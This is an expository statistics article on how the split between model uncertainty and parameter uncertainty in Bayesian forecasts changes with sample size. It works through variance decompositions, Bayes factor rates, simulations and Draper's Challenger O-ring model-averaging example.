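# Uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty within a model: how their relative size changes with sample size

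## The two kinds of uncertainty and how they are separated

A statistical model is a set of assumptions linking the available data to the quantity being forecast. A forecast can be wrong because the model's assumptions are mistaken or because its parameters, the numerical values estimated from limited data, are off. Statisticians call uncertainty about the assumptions model uncertainty and uncertainty about the values parameter uncertainty. A common claim is that model uncertainty dominates when data are few and becomes less important as they accumulate. Testing this claim requires exact definitions of both kinds, and those definitions depend in part on how the forecaster writes the models down.

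### Structure, parameters and noise

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, divides a model into a structure S and parameters θ. In a forecast of a town's electricity demand from temperature, for example, the structure might be that demand rises in a straight line with temperature and that daily deviations from the line follow a normal distribution. The parameters are then the height and slope of the line and the size of the deviations. A rival structure might have demand rising along a curve. Parameters are specific to their structure, so the slope of the straight line has no counterpart in a model without a straight line.

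Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about these numerical values, assuming the structure is right. Outcome noise is the variation that would remain if the forecaster knew the structure and the values exactly, since two days with the same temperature still differ in demand. Uncertainty about the structure is a third source. *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* (2000) distinguishes the same three sources for quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin, and criticises actuaries for commonly treating only the noise with any rigour. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987) had already argued in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* for carrying uncertainty about the modelling step through to the final decision.

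The simplest case in which noise and parameter uncertainty come apart is a run of n independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance σ². Suppose the forecaster's prior distribution for the mean (what they believed about it before seeing the data) is itself normal, with variance τ². The variance of the forecast for the next measurement is then, as Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, set out,

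σ² + 1 / (n/σ² + 1/τ²).

The first term is outcome noise, which no amount of data removes. The second is parameter uncertainty, which falls as n grows. Only the second term matters to someone who wants to know the long-run average rather than the next measurement.

### Probabilities for models

Uncertainty about which model is right is defined over a list of candidates M₁, …, M_K, which contains every model that receives any weight in the analysis. In the Bayesian treatment, the forecaster gives each model a prior probability P(Mᵢ) and its parameters θᵢ a prior distribution. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, describe the result as one large model that draws a model from the list, then that model's parameter values, then the data.

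How well a model predicted the observed data y is the probability it gave to them, averaged over its prior for the parameters:

p(y | Mᵢ) = ∫ p(y | θᵢ, Mᵢ) p(θᵢ | Mᵢ) dθᵢ.

The Bayes factor for one model against another is the ratio of two such averages. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, and rescaling so that the whole list sums to 1 gives the posterior model probabilities:

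P(Mᵢ | y) = p(y | Mᵢ) P(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ).

Suppose two models, A and B, each have a prior probability of 0.5, and the data are 7/3 times as probable under A as under B, which is a Bayes factor of 7/3. The posterior probabilities are then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A forecaster who started with 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B would need a Bayes factor of 3.5 in favour of A to reach the same posterior probabilities.

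Bayesian model averaging combines the models' forecasts, weighting each by its model's posterior probability. Bayesians already average the forecast within each model over the plausible parameter values, and Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, presents model averaging as the same operation applied across models.

The weights are more sensitive to the prior than the forecasts they combine. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, under a normal prior with a scale of 10. If the forecaster widens the scale to 100, the estimate barely moves, because both priors are nearly flat over that range. But the model's average p(y | M) falls by a factor of about ten, because the wider prior puts more of its probability on parameter values that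 predicted the data badly. If that happened to model A above, its odds would drop from 7:3 to 7:30 and its posterior probability from 0.7 to 0.19, although A's own forecast would be practically the same. Steel adds that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows.

If the true data-generating process is on the list of models (the M-closed situation), a posterior probability of 0.7 for model A can be the probability that A is that process. In the M-open situation no model on the list is true, and the number can at most express how well A has done against the other listed models. Yao and colleagues use M-open only for cases in which nobody can write the true model down, and M-complete for cases in which the analyst has a true model in mind but works with simpler ones for convenience. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026), however, applies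 M-open to simulations whose true model the experimenters knew and left off the list, and *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) describes the definitions of M-complete and M-open as not entirely settled. The broad sense of M-open, that no model on the list is true, is enough for examining how the two kinds of uncertainty change with sample size.

### The variance identity

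Let model i have posterior probability pᵢ, and let its forecast have mean mᵢ and variance sᵢ². The averaged forecast has mean m = Σ pᵢmᵢ. Its variance is the expected squared distance of the outcome from m. Under model i that distance is (outcome − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m). On squaring and averaging, the first part contributes sᵢ² and the second (mᵢ − m)², while the cross term disappears because the outcome is on average equal to mᵢ if model i holds. Weighting by the pᵢ gives

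total variance = Σ pᵢsᵢ² + Σ pᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The first sum is the within-model variance, the average of the models' forecast variances. It contains parameter uncertainty and, when the target is a single outcome, outcome noise. The second sum is the between-model variance, the weighted spread of the models' mean forecasts around their average.

With the weights 0.7 and 0.3 from above, if model A forecasts 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and model B forecasts 16 with a standard deviation of 3, the average forecast is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 = 11.8. The within-model variance is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. The between-model variance is 0.7 × (10 − 11.8)² + 0.3 × (16 − 11.8)² = 2.268 + 5.292 = 7.56. The total variance is 13.06, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.6, larger than either model's own.

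Chaudhuri and colleagues show that a second application of the same identity, inside each model, separates noise from parameter uncertainty. Suppose noise makes up 3.6 of model A's variance of 4, and 8.1 of model B's variance of 9:

| | Weight | Central forecast | Outcome noise | Parameter uncertainty | Between-model variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.4 | – | 4 |
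| Model B | 0.3 | 16 | 8.1 | 0.9 | – | 9 |
| Average of both | 1 | 11.8 | 4.95 | 0.55 | 7.56 | 13.06 |

Disagreement between the models makes up 58% of the variance for a single outcome. For a long-run average, where the noise drops out, it makes up 7.56 of 8.11, or 93%. The share therefore depends on what the forecaster wants to know, even with the same two models and the same data.

Model selection means choosing one model with the data and then forecasting as if it had been known in advance. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, describe this as standard statistical practice. Draper points out that it amounts to giving the chosen model a weight of 1 in the identity, which makes the second sum zero, and adds that zero is often inappropriate. In the example, a forecaster who selects model A reports 10 with a variance of 4, less than a third of the total variance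 of 13.06. If both forecasts are normal, the 95% interval runs from about 6.1 to 13.9. Under the forecaster's own model probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the outcome has only about a 74% chance of falling in that interval.

Searching for a model can also distort the estimate of uncertainty within it. Draper recounts a simulation by Adams (1991) of 114 strategies for building a regression, run on 10 to 70 observations and 5 to 30 candidate predictors, none related to the outcome. A valid test of the fit should have given an average p-value of 0.5. Every strategy that picked its variables by stepwise search or by the common criterion Cp gave an average below 0.01, and the most opportunistic ones averaged well below 0.001. Fitting noise in this way makes the selected model look more accurate than it is, so its reported variance is probably too small as well.

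### Where the line falls depends on how the models are written

Draper notes that one can often express the same model as a structure with parameters in more than one way, which matters for any comparison of the two kinds of uncertainty. Labels also differ between fields. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (2026), which studies a regression method built from local rules, uses "model uncertainty" to cover variation in both the choice of rules and their coefficients. By that definition, the model uncertainty in the table would be 8.11 instead of 7.56.

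Even when everyone agrees on the labels, the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the models are written. Models A and B can be combined into a single model with a parameter λ, whose forecast has mean 10 + 6λ and variance 4 + 5λ. This is model A at λ = 0 and model B at λ = 1. If λ can only be 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the forecast is unchanged and its total variance is still 13.06. But the 7.56 that was between-model variance is now parameter uncertainty, and the between-model variance is zero.

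Now let λ take any value from 0 to 1. This is continuous model expansion, which embeds separate models in a larger family that contains each of them as a special case. Suppose the data place λ at about 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The central forecast is again 11.8, and the average variance at a given λ is again 5.5, but uncertainty about λ adds only 36 × 0.01 = 0.36, for a total of 5.86. This time the forecast distribution is different because it includes intermediate possibilities that the two-model list ruled out. Deciding whether such intermediates exist requires knowledge of the subject matter, which the identity does not provide.

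Draper's historical example is Fisher's 1935 analysis of Darwin's paired measurements of the heights of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants, which assumed normal errors. In 1962 Box and Tiao replaced that assumption with a family of symmetric error distributions indexed by a shape parameter, ranging from the flat uniform through the normal to the sharply peaked double exponential. If an analyst lists just those three shapes, as Spiegelhalter did in 1981 to approximate the family, uncertainty about the shape is uncertainty between models, whereas in Box and Tiao's version it is parameter uncertainty. Draper also notes that Box and Tiao's analysis can end with less uncertainty about the average height difference than Fisher's, even though it starts with more uncertainty about the model.

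Some statisticians prefer the expanded version wherever it is possible. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends that, when either model A or model B might be true, analysts give up statements such as "40% for A and 60% for B" and build a model that includes both. In its example, voters might prefer the candidate closest to their own position or the one who leans furthest in their direction, and the recommended model lets them weigh both. Yao and colleagues share the preference but concede that building the larger model can take a lot of thought and computing. Draper finds cases with no obvious smooth path between the alternatives, such as the distinct economic scenarios behind a set of oil price forecasts. Two competent analysts can therefore face the same problem and report different between-model variances, large if the models are kept separate and zero if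 they are combined into one.

The division also depends on the order in which the analyst considers the sources of uncertainty. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, prove that once the models and priors are fixed, the total stays the same no matter how often or in what order the analyst applies the identity, though the individual terms change. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether a trend is straight or curved and whether rainfall belongs in the model. After the data, the probabilities are 0.4 for straight without rainfall, 0.1 for straight with it, 0.1 for curved without it and 0.4 for curved with it. The straight models forecast 10 and the curved ones 16, whether or not they include rainfall. The variance among the four forecasts is 9. An analyst who conditions on the trend first attributes all 9 to the trend and nothing to rainfall. An analyst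 who starts with rainfall finds an average forecast of 11.2 without it and 14.8 with it, and attributes 3.24 to rainfall and 5.76 to the trend. Rainfall gets a share because, after the data, a model that includes it is more likely to be curved.

Chaudhuri and colleagues find the same effect for normal data with unknown mean and variance. Under one common choice of prior, uncertainty about the variance accounts for part of the forecast variance if it comes first and none of it if the mean comes first. For models and their parameters, however, they regard putting models first as the only sensible order, because parameters exist only inside their models. The split into within-model and between-model variance is therefore well defined once the analyst has chosen a list of models and its priors, and any statement about the two parts applies only to that list.

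### The common claim

On these definitions, the claim is that between-model variance is larger than parameter uncertainty when data are few, but shrinks until it matters less as data accumulate. Draper comes close to the first part when he calls small samples "precisely when structural uncertainty is greatest". He says this while explaining why forecasters with few data cannot spare any for checking their models, and he gives no derivation. His remark is also only about structural uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is greatest in small samples too, so the claim needs a comparison of how fast each one shrinks.

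Draper's argument about the space of all possible models counts against the second half of the claim. A model for n yes-or-no observations in sequence assigns a probability to each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences. With ten observations that takes 1,023 free numbers, and the count grows exponentially with n, much faster than information about which models are plausible. If the list of models kept growing this way, data would never settle the structure. The claim could hold only if the analyst keeps the list fixed, or expands it slowly, as the data come in.

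For two models, the between-model variance simplifies to p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of one of them and d is the distance between their central forecasts. In the example it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 36 = 7.56. Dustin and Clarke observe that a term of this kind can vanish either because the probability settles on a single model or because the models that keep some probability give the same forecast. They also warn that we can infer little about its relative size in any finite sample from its eventual disappearance.

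The claim therefore depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail on its own. First, the true model must be among those considered. If it is not, p may approach 1 for a wrong model, and the between-model variance then goes to zero while the error remains. Second, the data must be enough to distinguish between the models under the conditions being forecast. Draper's analysis of the Challenger space shuttle includes models that agree almost perfectly over the temperatures of past flights but disagree widely at the temperature of the fatal launch. Third, for model uncertainty to dominate in small samples, the models must differ by more than the noise in the data. If models A and B had forecast 10 and 11 instead of 10 and 16, the between-model variance could not have exceeded 0.25 for any p, which is less than the parameter uncertainty of either model.

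## How fast each kind shrinks when the true model is on the list

The common claim that model uncertainty dominates when data are few and loses importance as data accumulate is most likely to hold when the model list is fixed and contains the true model, and the forecast is for the same conditions as the data. In that setting, parameter uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and between-model variance usually falls faster. This supports the second half of the claim, but the first half does not follow, because a quantity that eventually falls faster can still start out smaller.

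### Parameter uncertainty

For a normal mean with known variance σ², parameter uncertainty is close to σ²/n once n is large, whatever the prior variance. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to most models with a fixed number of parameters. As n grows, the posterior distribution of a parameter approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. Its variance is 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much information one observation provides about the parameter. The theorem requires that the model is true, that the probability of the data varies smoothly with the parameter, and that the prior does not rule out values near the true one. The variance of a forecast that depends smoothly on the parameter falls at the same rate, so 100 times as much data cuts the forecast's standard deviation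 to a tenth.

The n in this formula counts only observations that bear on the parameter. Chaudhuri and colleagues analyse a table of measurements in which each cell is the sum of a row effect, a column effect and noise. The rows might be crop varieties and the columns fields. They take a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 2 for each effect, and two fields. Adding varieties reduces uncertainty about the field effects, but each variety still has only two measurements. Uncertainty about a variety's effect therefore adds 0.4 to the noise variance of 1, however many varieties the table contains.

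### The odds between models

The simplest case has two models, neither with any parameters to estimate. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by the observation's probability under that model divided by its probability under the wrong one. The log odds therefore grow by a positive average amount K per observation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the wrong model from the true one. After n observations the log odds are about nK, so the odds grow exponentially, like e^(nK). For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means a distance δ apart, K is δ²/2. With δ = 1, twenty observations typically give odds of about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1.

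Models with parameters need one more step, because p(y | M) is then an average over the prior. Chib and Kuffner (2016), in *Bayes Factor Consistency*, start from an identity that holds at every value of the parameters θ:

p(y | M) = p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) / p(θ | y, M).

At the maximum likelihood estimate, the first factor is the highest probability the model can give to the data, written L̂, and the prior density is a number that hardly changes with n. The posterior density in the denominator does change. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√n in the direction of each parameter, and since its total probability stays at 1, its peak must rise. With k parameters the peak height grows like n^(k/2), so that, apart from a term that stays bounded,

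log p(y | M) ≈ log L̂ − (k/2) log n.

Multiplying the right-hand side by −2 gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. BIC's penalty for an extra parameter thus comes from the same narrowing that reduces parameter uncertainty.

When two models are nested, the formula implies that the odds against the wrong one grow much faster if the larger model is true. The larger model then fits better by a factor that grows exponentially in n, and the penalty for its extra parameters is negligible beside that factor. If the smaller model is true, the extra parameters fit only noise, so the larger model fits better only by a bounded random factor, and the odds against it grow only like √n for each needless parameter. *Occam Factor for Gaussian Models With Unknown Variance Structure* (2021) states the same result for a broad class of nested models: the log Bayes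 factor grows linearly in n when the larger model is true and logarithmically when the smaller one is.

The gap is large at ordinary sample sizes. In the simulations in *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023), evidence for a true smaller model never reached 10, while evidence for a true larger model could pass a million on the same scale.

Rossell (2018), in *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria in regression*, shows that, across a whole list of models, those that contain the true one plus needless parameters lose posterior probability as a power of n, while those that leave out a real effect lose it exponentially. He also proves that the chance that the most probable model is not the true one is at most twice the posterior probability that all the other models together receive on average.

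These rates assume that the list stays fixed. Suppose the true regression needs only a few predictors, the analyst also has 100 irrelevant ones, and every model has the same prior probability. With 400 observations, a model that adds one irrelevant predictor typically has at least about 1/20 of the true model's posterior probability. The 100 such models together therefore have about five times the probability of the true one.

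Rossell lists three remedies: wider priors for the parameters, a prior over models that favours small ones, and priors with zero density at the value where a parameter would drop out of the model. The first two penalise larger models regardless of the data. In his examples with 5, 10 or 20 real effects, strong penalties of this kind substantially reduced the chance of detecting those effects.

Chib and Kuffner note that the odds eventually settle on the right model for any given true parameter value, but no single sample size is enough for all values, because an effect close to zero takes a very large sample to distinguish from zero. An effect that shrinks as n grows may never become distinguishable, which is a case for the frequentist treatment of model choice.

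### An example followed from no data to 200 observations

Suppose measurements come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean μ, and the forecaster wants to know μ, the long-run average. Model M0 fixes μ at 0. Model M1 gives μ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. M0 is a special case of M1, and each model has a prior probability of 0.5.

Everything the data reveal about μ is in their average ȳ. Under M0, ȳ is normal around 0 with variance 1/n. Under M1 its variance is 1 + 1/n, since μ itself varies. The ratio of the two densities is the Bayes factor for M1 against M0:

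B = exp( n²ȳ² / (2(n + 1)) ) / √(n + 1).

The exponential is the gain in fit, and the square root is the penalty. The posterior probability of M1 is w = B/(1 + B).

M1's central forecast is nȳ/(n + 1), with variance 1/(n + 1). M0's forecast is 0, with no uncertainty at all. The within-model variance is therefore w/(n + 1), the between-model variance is w(1 − w) times the square of M1's central forecast, and dividing the second by the first gives

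between / within = (1 − w) n²ȳ² / (n + 1).

The table shows these quantities with the observed average held at 0.3. Real averages vary from sample to sample, so the last column gives the mean ratio over all samples that a true μ of 0.3 could generate.

| n | Probability of M1 | Within-model variance | Between-model variance | Ratio at ȳ = 0.3 | Mean ratio when μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
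| 1 | 0.42 | 0.210 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.028 | 0.0160 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.016 | 0.0183 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.011 | 0.0213 | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.0089 | 0.0083 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.998 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

In this example the common claim is wrong for small samples. With one observation, parameter uncertainty is nearly forty times as large as between-model variance. Both models forecast 0 before any data arrive, and their forecasts diverge only as M1's estimate moves towards 0.3. Between-model variance first exceeds parameter uncertainty at around n = 20, is largest relative to it at n = 51, and drops below it again shortly before n = 100.

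The factor n²ȳ²/(n + 1) in the ratio is the squared distance between the two forecasts, measured in units of M1's parameter variance, and it grows roughly in proportion to n. The other factor, 1 − w, is the probability of the wrong model, M0. It stays above a half until the gain in fit, about nȳ²/2 on the log scale, exceeds the penalty of about ½ log n, and then it falls exponentially. The ratio therefore peaks near the sample size at which nȳ² equals log n, which is about 41 here. Below that size M0 is the more probable model even though it is false, so someone who selected a model at n = 20 would choose M0 and report that μ is exactly 0, with no uncertainty.

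The averages in the last column also rise and then fall, but they peak lower and decline more slowly. At n = 200 the average ratio is 0.35 instead of 0.03, because some samples happen to have a mean well below 0.3, which leaves M0 with a sizeable probability for longer.

The height and position of the peak depend on the size of the effect. If the observed average is 0.1, the ratio peaks at about 3.3, near n = 570. If the average is 1, the ratio peaks just below 1, at n = 4, so model uncertainty never dominates. A large effect can be detected before its parameter variance has shrunk much. When the effect is small, the estimate becomes fairly precise long before the forecaster can tell whether the effect is real.

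The peak also depends on the prior. Giving M1 a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, with the average still at 0.3, raises the peak from 1.9 to 5.1 and moves it to a little over 80 observations. The wider prior lowers M1's probability, so more observations are needed to reject the false M0. BIC ignores the prior and gives a Bayes factor of 1.34 at n = 50, while the exact value is 1.27 under the original prior and about 0.13 under the wider one.

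### Models that disagree before any data arrive

People often compare models like M0 and M1 to decide whether to include an effect. Other lists contain models whose forecasts differ from the outset. Suppose two models both treat μ as unknown, with measurements of variance 1 as before, but their priors come from rival theories. One prior has mean −1 and the other has mean 1, and both have variance 0.25. Each model has a prior probability of 0.5.

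Before any data, the within-model variance is 0.25 and the between-model variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1, so the ratio of between-model to within-model variance is 4, and this time the first half of the claim holds. After n observations, each model's forecast variance is 1/(n + 4) and their central forecasts are 8/(n + 4) apart. If one of the models then has probability p, the ratio is 64p(1 − p)/(n + 4). If the observed average stays at 0.3, the ratio never rises, falling to 3.0 at n = 1, 0.59 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 50 and 0.02 at n = 200.

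Between-model variance disappears here because the two models' estimates of μ, and therefore their forecasts, converge as the sample grows. The forecaster still never finds out which model is right. Both models allow every value of μ, so the data cannot rule out either one, and the probability of the model centred on 1 levels off at about 0.92.

Whether model uncertainty dominates in small samples therefore depends on how far apart the models' prior forecasts are, compared with the spread of each one. Widening both priors in this example to a variance of 4 would cut the starting ratio from 4 to 0.25. The vague priors that many analysts choose to appear neutral make parameter uncertainty the larger of the two at the start, almost by construction.

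### When the smaller model is true

The second half of the claim has an exception even with the true model on the list. Suppose that in the example of M0 and M1 the true mean is 0. The observed average is then of order 1/√n, and one can write it as ȳ = z/√n, where z is a standard normal variable. Substituting this into the formula for the ratio gives

between / within = (1 − w) z² n/(n + 1).

As n grows, w goes to 0 and the ratio of between-model to within-model variance approaches z² instead of shrinking. The average of z² is 1, and at any large sample size it exceeds 1 in about 32% of samples, which makes between-model variance the larger part in those samples.

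Both variances shrink to zero faster than the usual 1/n. The within-model variance is w/(n + 1), and w falls like 1/√n, so the within-model variance falls like n^(−3/2). The between-model variance falls at the same rate because it is the product of w and a squared forecast of order 1/n. With z = 1.5 and 10,000 observations, w is about 0.03, the within-model variance is about 0.000003 and the between-model variance is about 0.0000065. The ratio of between-model to within-model variance is 2.2, but the standard deviation of the averaged forecast is only 0.003, compared with 0.01 for M1 alone.

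The ratio of between-model to within-model variance shrinks with sample size if the forecast also depends on a parameter that both models have to estimate. Suppose the quantity of interest is a baseline plus μ, and the forecaster estimates the baseline in both models from a separate set of n measurements. This adds 1/n to the within-model variance. The between-model variance is unchanged and still falls like n^(−3/2), so the ratio shrinks like 1/√n. With z = 1.5, the ratio is about 0.32 at n = 100 and 0.06 at n = 10,000, compared with 1.7 and 2.2 without the baseline.

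Which of the two applies depends on what is being forecast. In a drug trial, a forecast of patients' average outcome under treatment includes the baseline, so model uncertainty eventually becomes negligible beside parameter uncertainty. A forecast of the drug's effect leaves out the baseline, so if the drug does nothing, doubt about whether it has any effect remains as large a part of the variance as doubt about the effect's size, however large the trial.

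### Simulated and real data

Dustin and Clarke (2022), in *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance*, simulated a problem that contains both easy and hard model choices. Each observation is the number of successes in 30 trials. Of ten possible predictors, four affect the probability of success, with coefficients of 0.75, 0.25, −0.3 and 0.5, and the other six have coefficients of zero. The analyst does not know which predictors to include or which link function to use, the link function being the curve that turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability between 0 and 1. The candidate links are the logit (which generated the data), the probit and the complementary log-log.

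They split the forecast variance into three parts: uncertainty about the link, uncertainty about the predictors given the link, and a remainder they call "predictions". The shares at five of their eleven sample sizes were as follows.

| n | Predictions | Choice of predictors | Choice of link | Both choices together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
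| 70 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 120 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The share of variance due to the choice of predictors falls from 43% to 4%, closely matching the claim. The share due to the choice of link rises from 4% to 19%. Their combined share is slightly less than half at n = 20, falls to 18% at n = 70 and then rises again.

The logit and probit curves are nearly identical except at probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the divergence K between the best-fitting versions of the two is tiny, and the exponential growth in the odds has little effect until n is very large. Until then, the two links keep giving slightly different forecasts while the parameter variance within each falls like 1/n, so the links' share rises. The same thing happens in the table for M0 and M1 between n = 1 and n = 50, but here the peak comes at a much larger n. Since the true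 link is on the list, the links' share should eventually fall too, but Dustin and Clarke's runs did not go far enough to show this. They report that the links' share overtook the predictions' share at around n = 475 and that by about n = 900 the predictions' share had become comparatively small.

The predictions term in this last result appears to be parameter uncertainty about the success probability, or about the expected count, without binomial noise. If the forecast is a count of successes in 30 trials, as Dustin and Clarke describe it, the term should also include that noise, which has variance 30q(1 − q) for a success probability q, or 7.5 when q is a half, at any sample size. Chaudhuri and colleagues derive the split for a simple binomial model, where the average of this noise is one term and uncertainty about q is the other. With the noise included, the predictions' share would approach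 100% as n grows, and the total variance would level off. Dustin and Clarke instead report that all the parts fall and the total becomes very small. Read this way, the shares compare model uncertainty with parameter uncertainty, which is the comparison the claim is about, but they do not describe the width of an interval for an actual count.

Dustin and Clarke warn that a part of the variance can gain in relative importance while it loses in absolute importance, and note that by the time the links dominate, the total is so small that its division no longer matters much. Similarly, in the example of M0 and M1, between-model variance is nearly twice the parameter uncertainty at n = 50, yet the standard deviation of the averaged forecast is 0.18, down from 0.46 with one observation. If the forecaster were predicting the next measurement instead of the long-run average, noise would add a variance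 of 1, and disagreement between the models would make up about 2% of the total even at its peak. An analyst deciding whether to keep several models needs to know how large the between-model term is in the units of the forecast, which a ratio alone does not show.

The same 2022 paper analyzes real data, with the noise included in the forecast. Dustin and Clarke used 81 physical and chemical properties of a material to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. They combined five methods (linear regression, a neural network, projection pursuit regression, a support vector machine and boosted decision trees) by stacking, which chooses the weights that predict held-out data best. With 499 observations, the between-model variance was 262 out of a total of 398, or 66%. With 21,262 observations, it was 7 out of 174, or 4%.

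This comparison gives only limited support for the claim, because each figure is the variance of the forecast for a single material, and the material differed each time. Part of the fall may come from how unusual the first material was. The weights also changed little. The boosted trees had 0.51 in the small sample and 0.52 in the large one, and the neural network had 0.26 in both. The fall in between-model variance therefore came mostly from the methods' forecasts moving closer together, as with the rival theories about μ, rather than from the weight concentrating on one method.

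## Forecasts outside the range of the data

The rates derived so far apply when the forecast is for the same conditions as the data. In the formula p(1 − p)d² for the between-model variance of two models, data move the probability p towards 0 or 1 only if the models' predictions differ for the observations, while d is the distance between their predictions at the point being forecast. Outside the range of the data, two models can give the observations almost the same probability and still make very different forecasts. More data of the same kind may then do little to resolve the difference.

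### The Challenger forecast

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986 because a joint on one of its two booster rockets failed. The boosters had six such joints in all, and two rubber O-rings sealed each one. The night before, engineers and managers debated whether cold made the rings more likely to fail. The forecast for launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F.

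The records of those flights gave the number of joints on which the primary O-ring had eroded. Erosion is one of two processes that together make a ring fail. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) treated the records as 138 yes-or-no observations, six per flight, and fitted a logistic regression on temperature. They forecast an average erosion probability of 0.88 for each joint at 31°F, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper calculates that about three direct observations at 31°F would give the same precision, and he considers this too precise for a temperature at which nobody had flown.

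He therefore averaged over six models from their sensitivity analysis, giving each the same prior probability. Three use temperature alone, with different link functions. Two add a term to the logit model, either the pressure at which technicians had tested the joints for leaks or the square of the temperature. The last assumes that temperature has no effect, as some people involved in the launch decision believed.

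| Model | Posterior probability | Average forecast at 31°F | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.282 | 0.971 | 0.009 |
| Logit, temperature | 0.286 | 0.900 | 0.0227 |
| Probit, temperature | 0.300 | 0.854 | 0.0327 |
| Logit, temperature and pressure | 0.064 | 0.878 | 0.0307 |
| Logit, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.537 | 0.204 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.0003 |
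| Average of all six | 1 | 0.88 | 0.0473 |

Within the range of past flights, the five models that include temperature have nearly identical curves. Two of them have an extra term, and their posterior probabilities are lower almost entirely because of the penalty for a third coefficient. That penalty alone would reduce the logit model's posterior probability from 0.286 to about 0.061, close to the 0.064 and 0.063 of the two larger models. At 31°F, which is outside that range, the five models' average forecasts run from 0.54 to 0.97 and their variances from 0.009 to 0.204.

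The within-model variance is 0.0338 and the between-model variance is 0.0135. Their total, 0.0473, is more than twice the variance under the logit model alone (0.0227), and the 90% interval widens to 0.33–1. By Draper's measure, the 138 observations now provide about as much information as one observation at 31°F.

Judging by the table, flights in warmer weather would separate the models slowly. The 138 observations moved the odds between the probit and complementary log-log models from 1 to only 1.06. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than a thousand flights, although so small a shift gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Testing a single joint at 31°F would have shifted the odds more than all 138 observations did. An eroded joint would have changed the odds by a factor of 0.971/0.854, or 1.14, and an intact one by a factor of 0.146/0.029, or about 5.

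Between-model variance makes up only about 29% of Draper's total variance. The model with squared temperature has a probability of 0.063, but it contributes 0.0129 to the within-model variance and 0.0073 to the between-model variance, together 43% of the total. Past flights hardly constrain whether its curve bends up or down in the cold, so most of its forecast distribution lies near 0 and near 1. Because the bend is a coefficient of this model, uncertainty about the curve's shape counts as parameter uncertainty.

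### How the result depends on the model list

Dustin and Clarke repeated the analysis with a longer list of 24 models, which combined the three link functions with all eight subsets of temperature, squared temperature and pressure. The variance of the forecast rose to 0.116, about two and a half times Draper's total. Of this, 0.0147 was within models, 0.0996 came from the choice of predictors given the link function, and 0.0017 came from the choice of link function.

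A variance of 0.116 exceeds the 0.083 of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, so the averaged forecast must put much of its probability near the two extremes. Some models forecast almost certain erosion and others hardly any.

Dustin and Clarke changed two things at once. They lengthened the list, and they replaced Draper's approximations with standard software for the posterior distributions and weights. They do not report the probabilities of the 24 models, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed. (They also misidentify two of Draper's six models, but this does not affect their own calculation.)

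The increase may have come from the six of the 24 models that leave out temperature. Their forecasts for 31°F are probably close to the overall erosion rate on past flights, about 0.05. If all the other models forecast about 0.9, these six would need a combined probability of roughly 17% to produce a between-model variance of 0.1. They would need less if the models with squared temperature contributed to the spread. In Draper's results, the only model without temperature had a probability of 0.5%.

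Shortening the list of models has the opposite effect. The second row of the next table shows the result of dropping the squared-temperature and no-effect models from Draper's six and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

| Model list | Within-model variance | Between-model variance | Total | Between-model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit model alone | 0.0227 | 0 | 0.0227 | 0% |
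| Draper's list without two models | 0.0223 | 0.0022 | 0.0245 | 9% |
| Draper's six models | 0.0338 | 0.0135 | 0.0473 | 29% |
| Dustin and Clarke's 24 models | 0.0147 | 0.1013 | 0.1160 | 87% |

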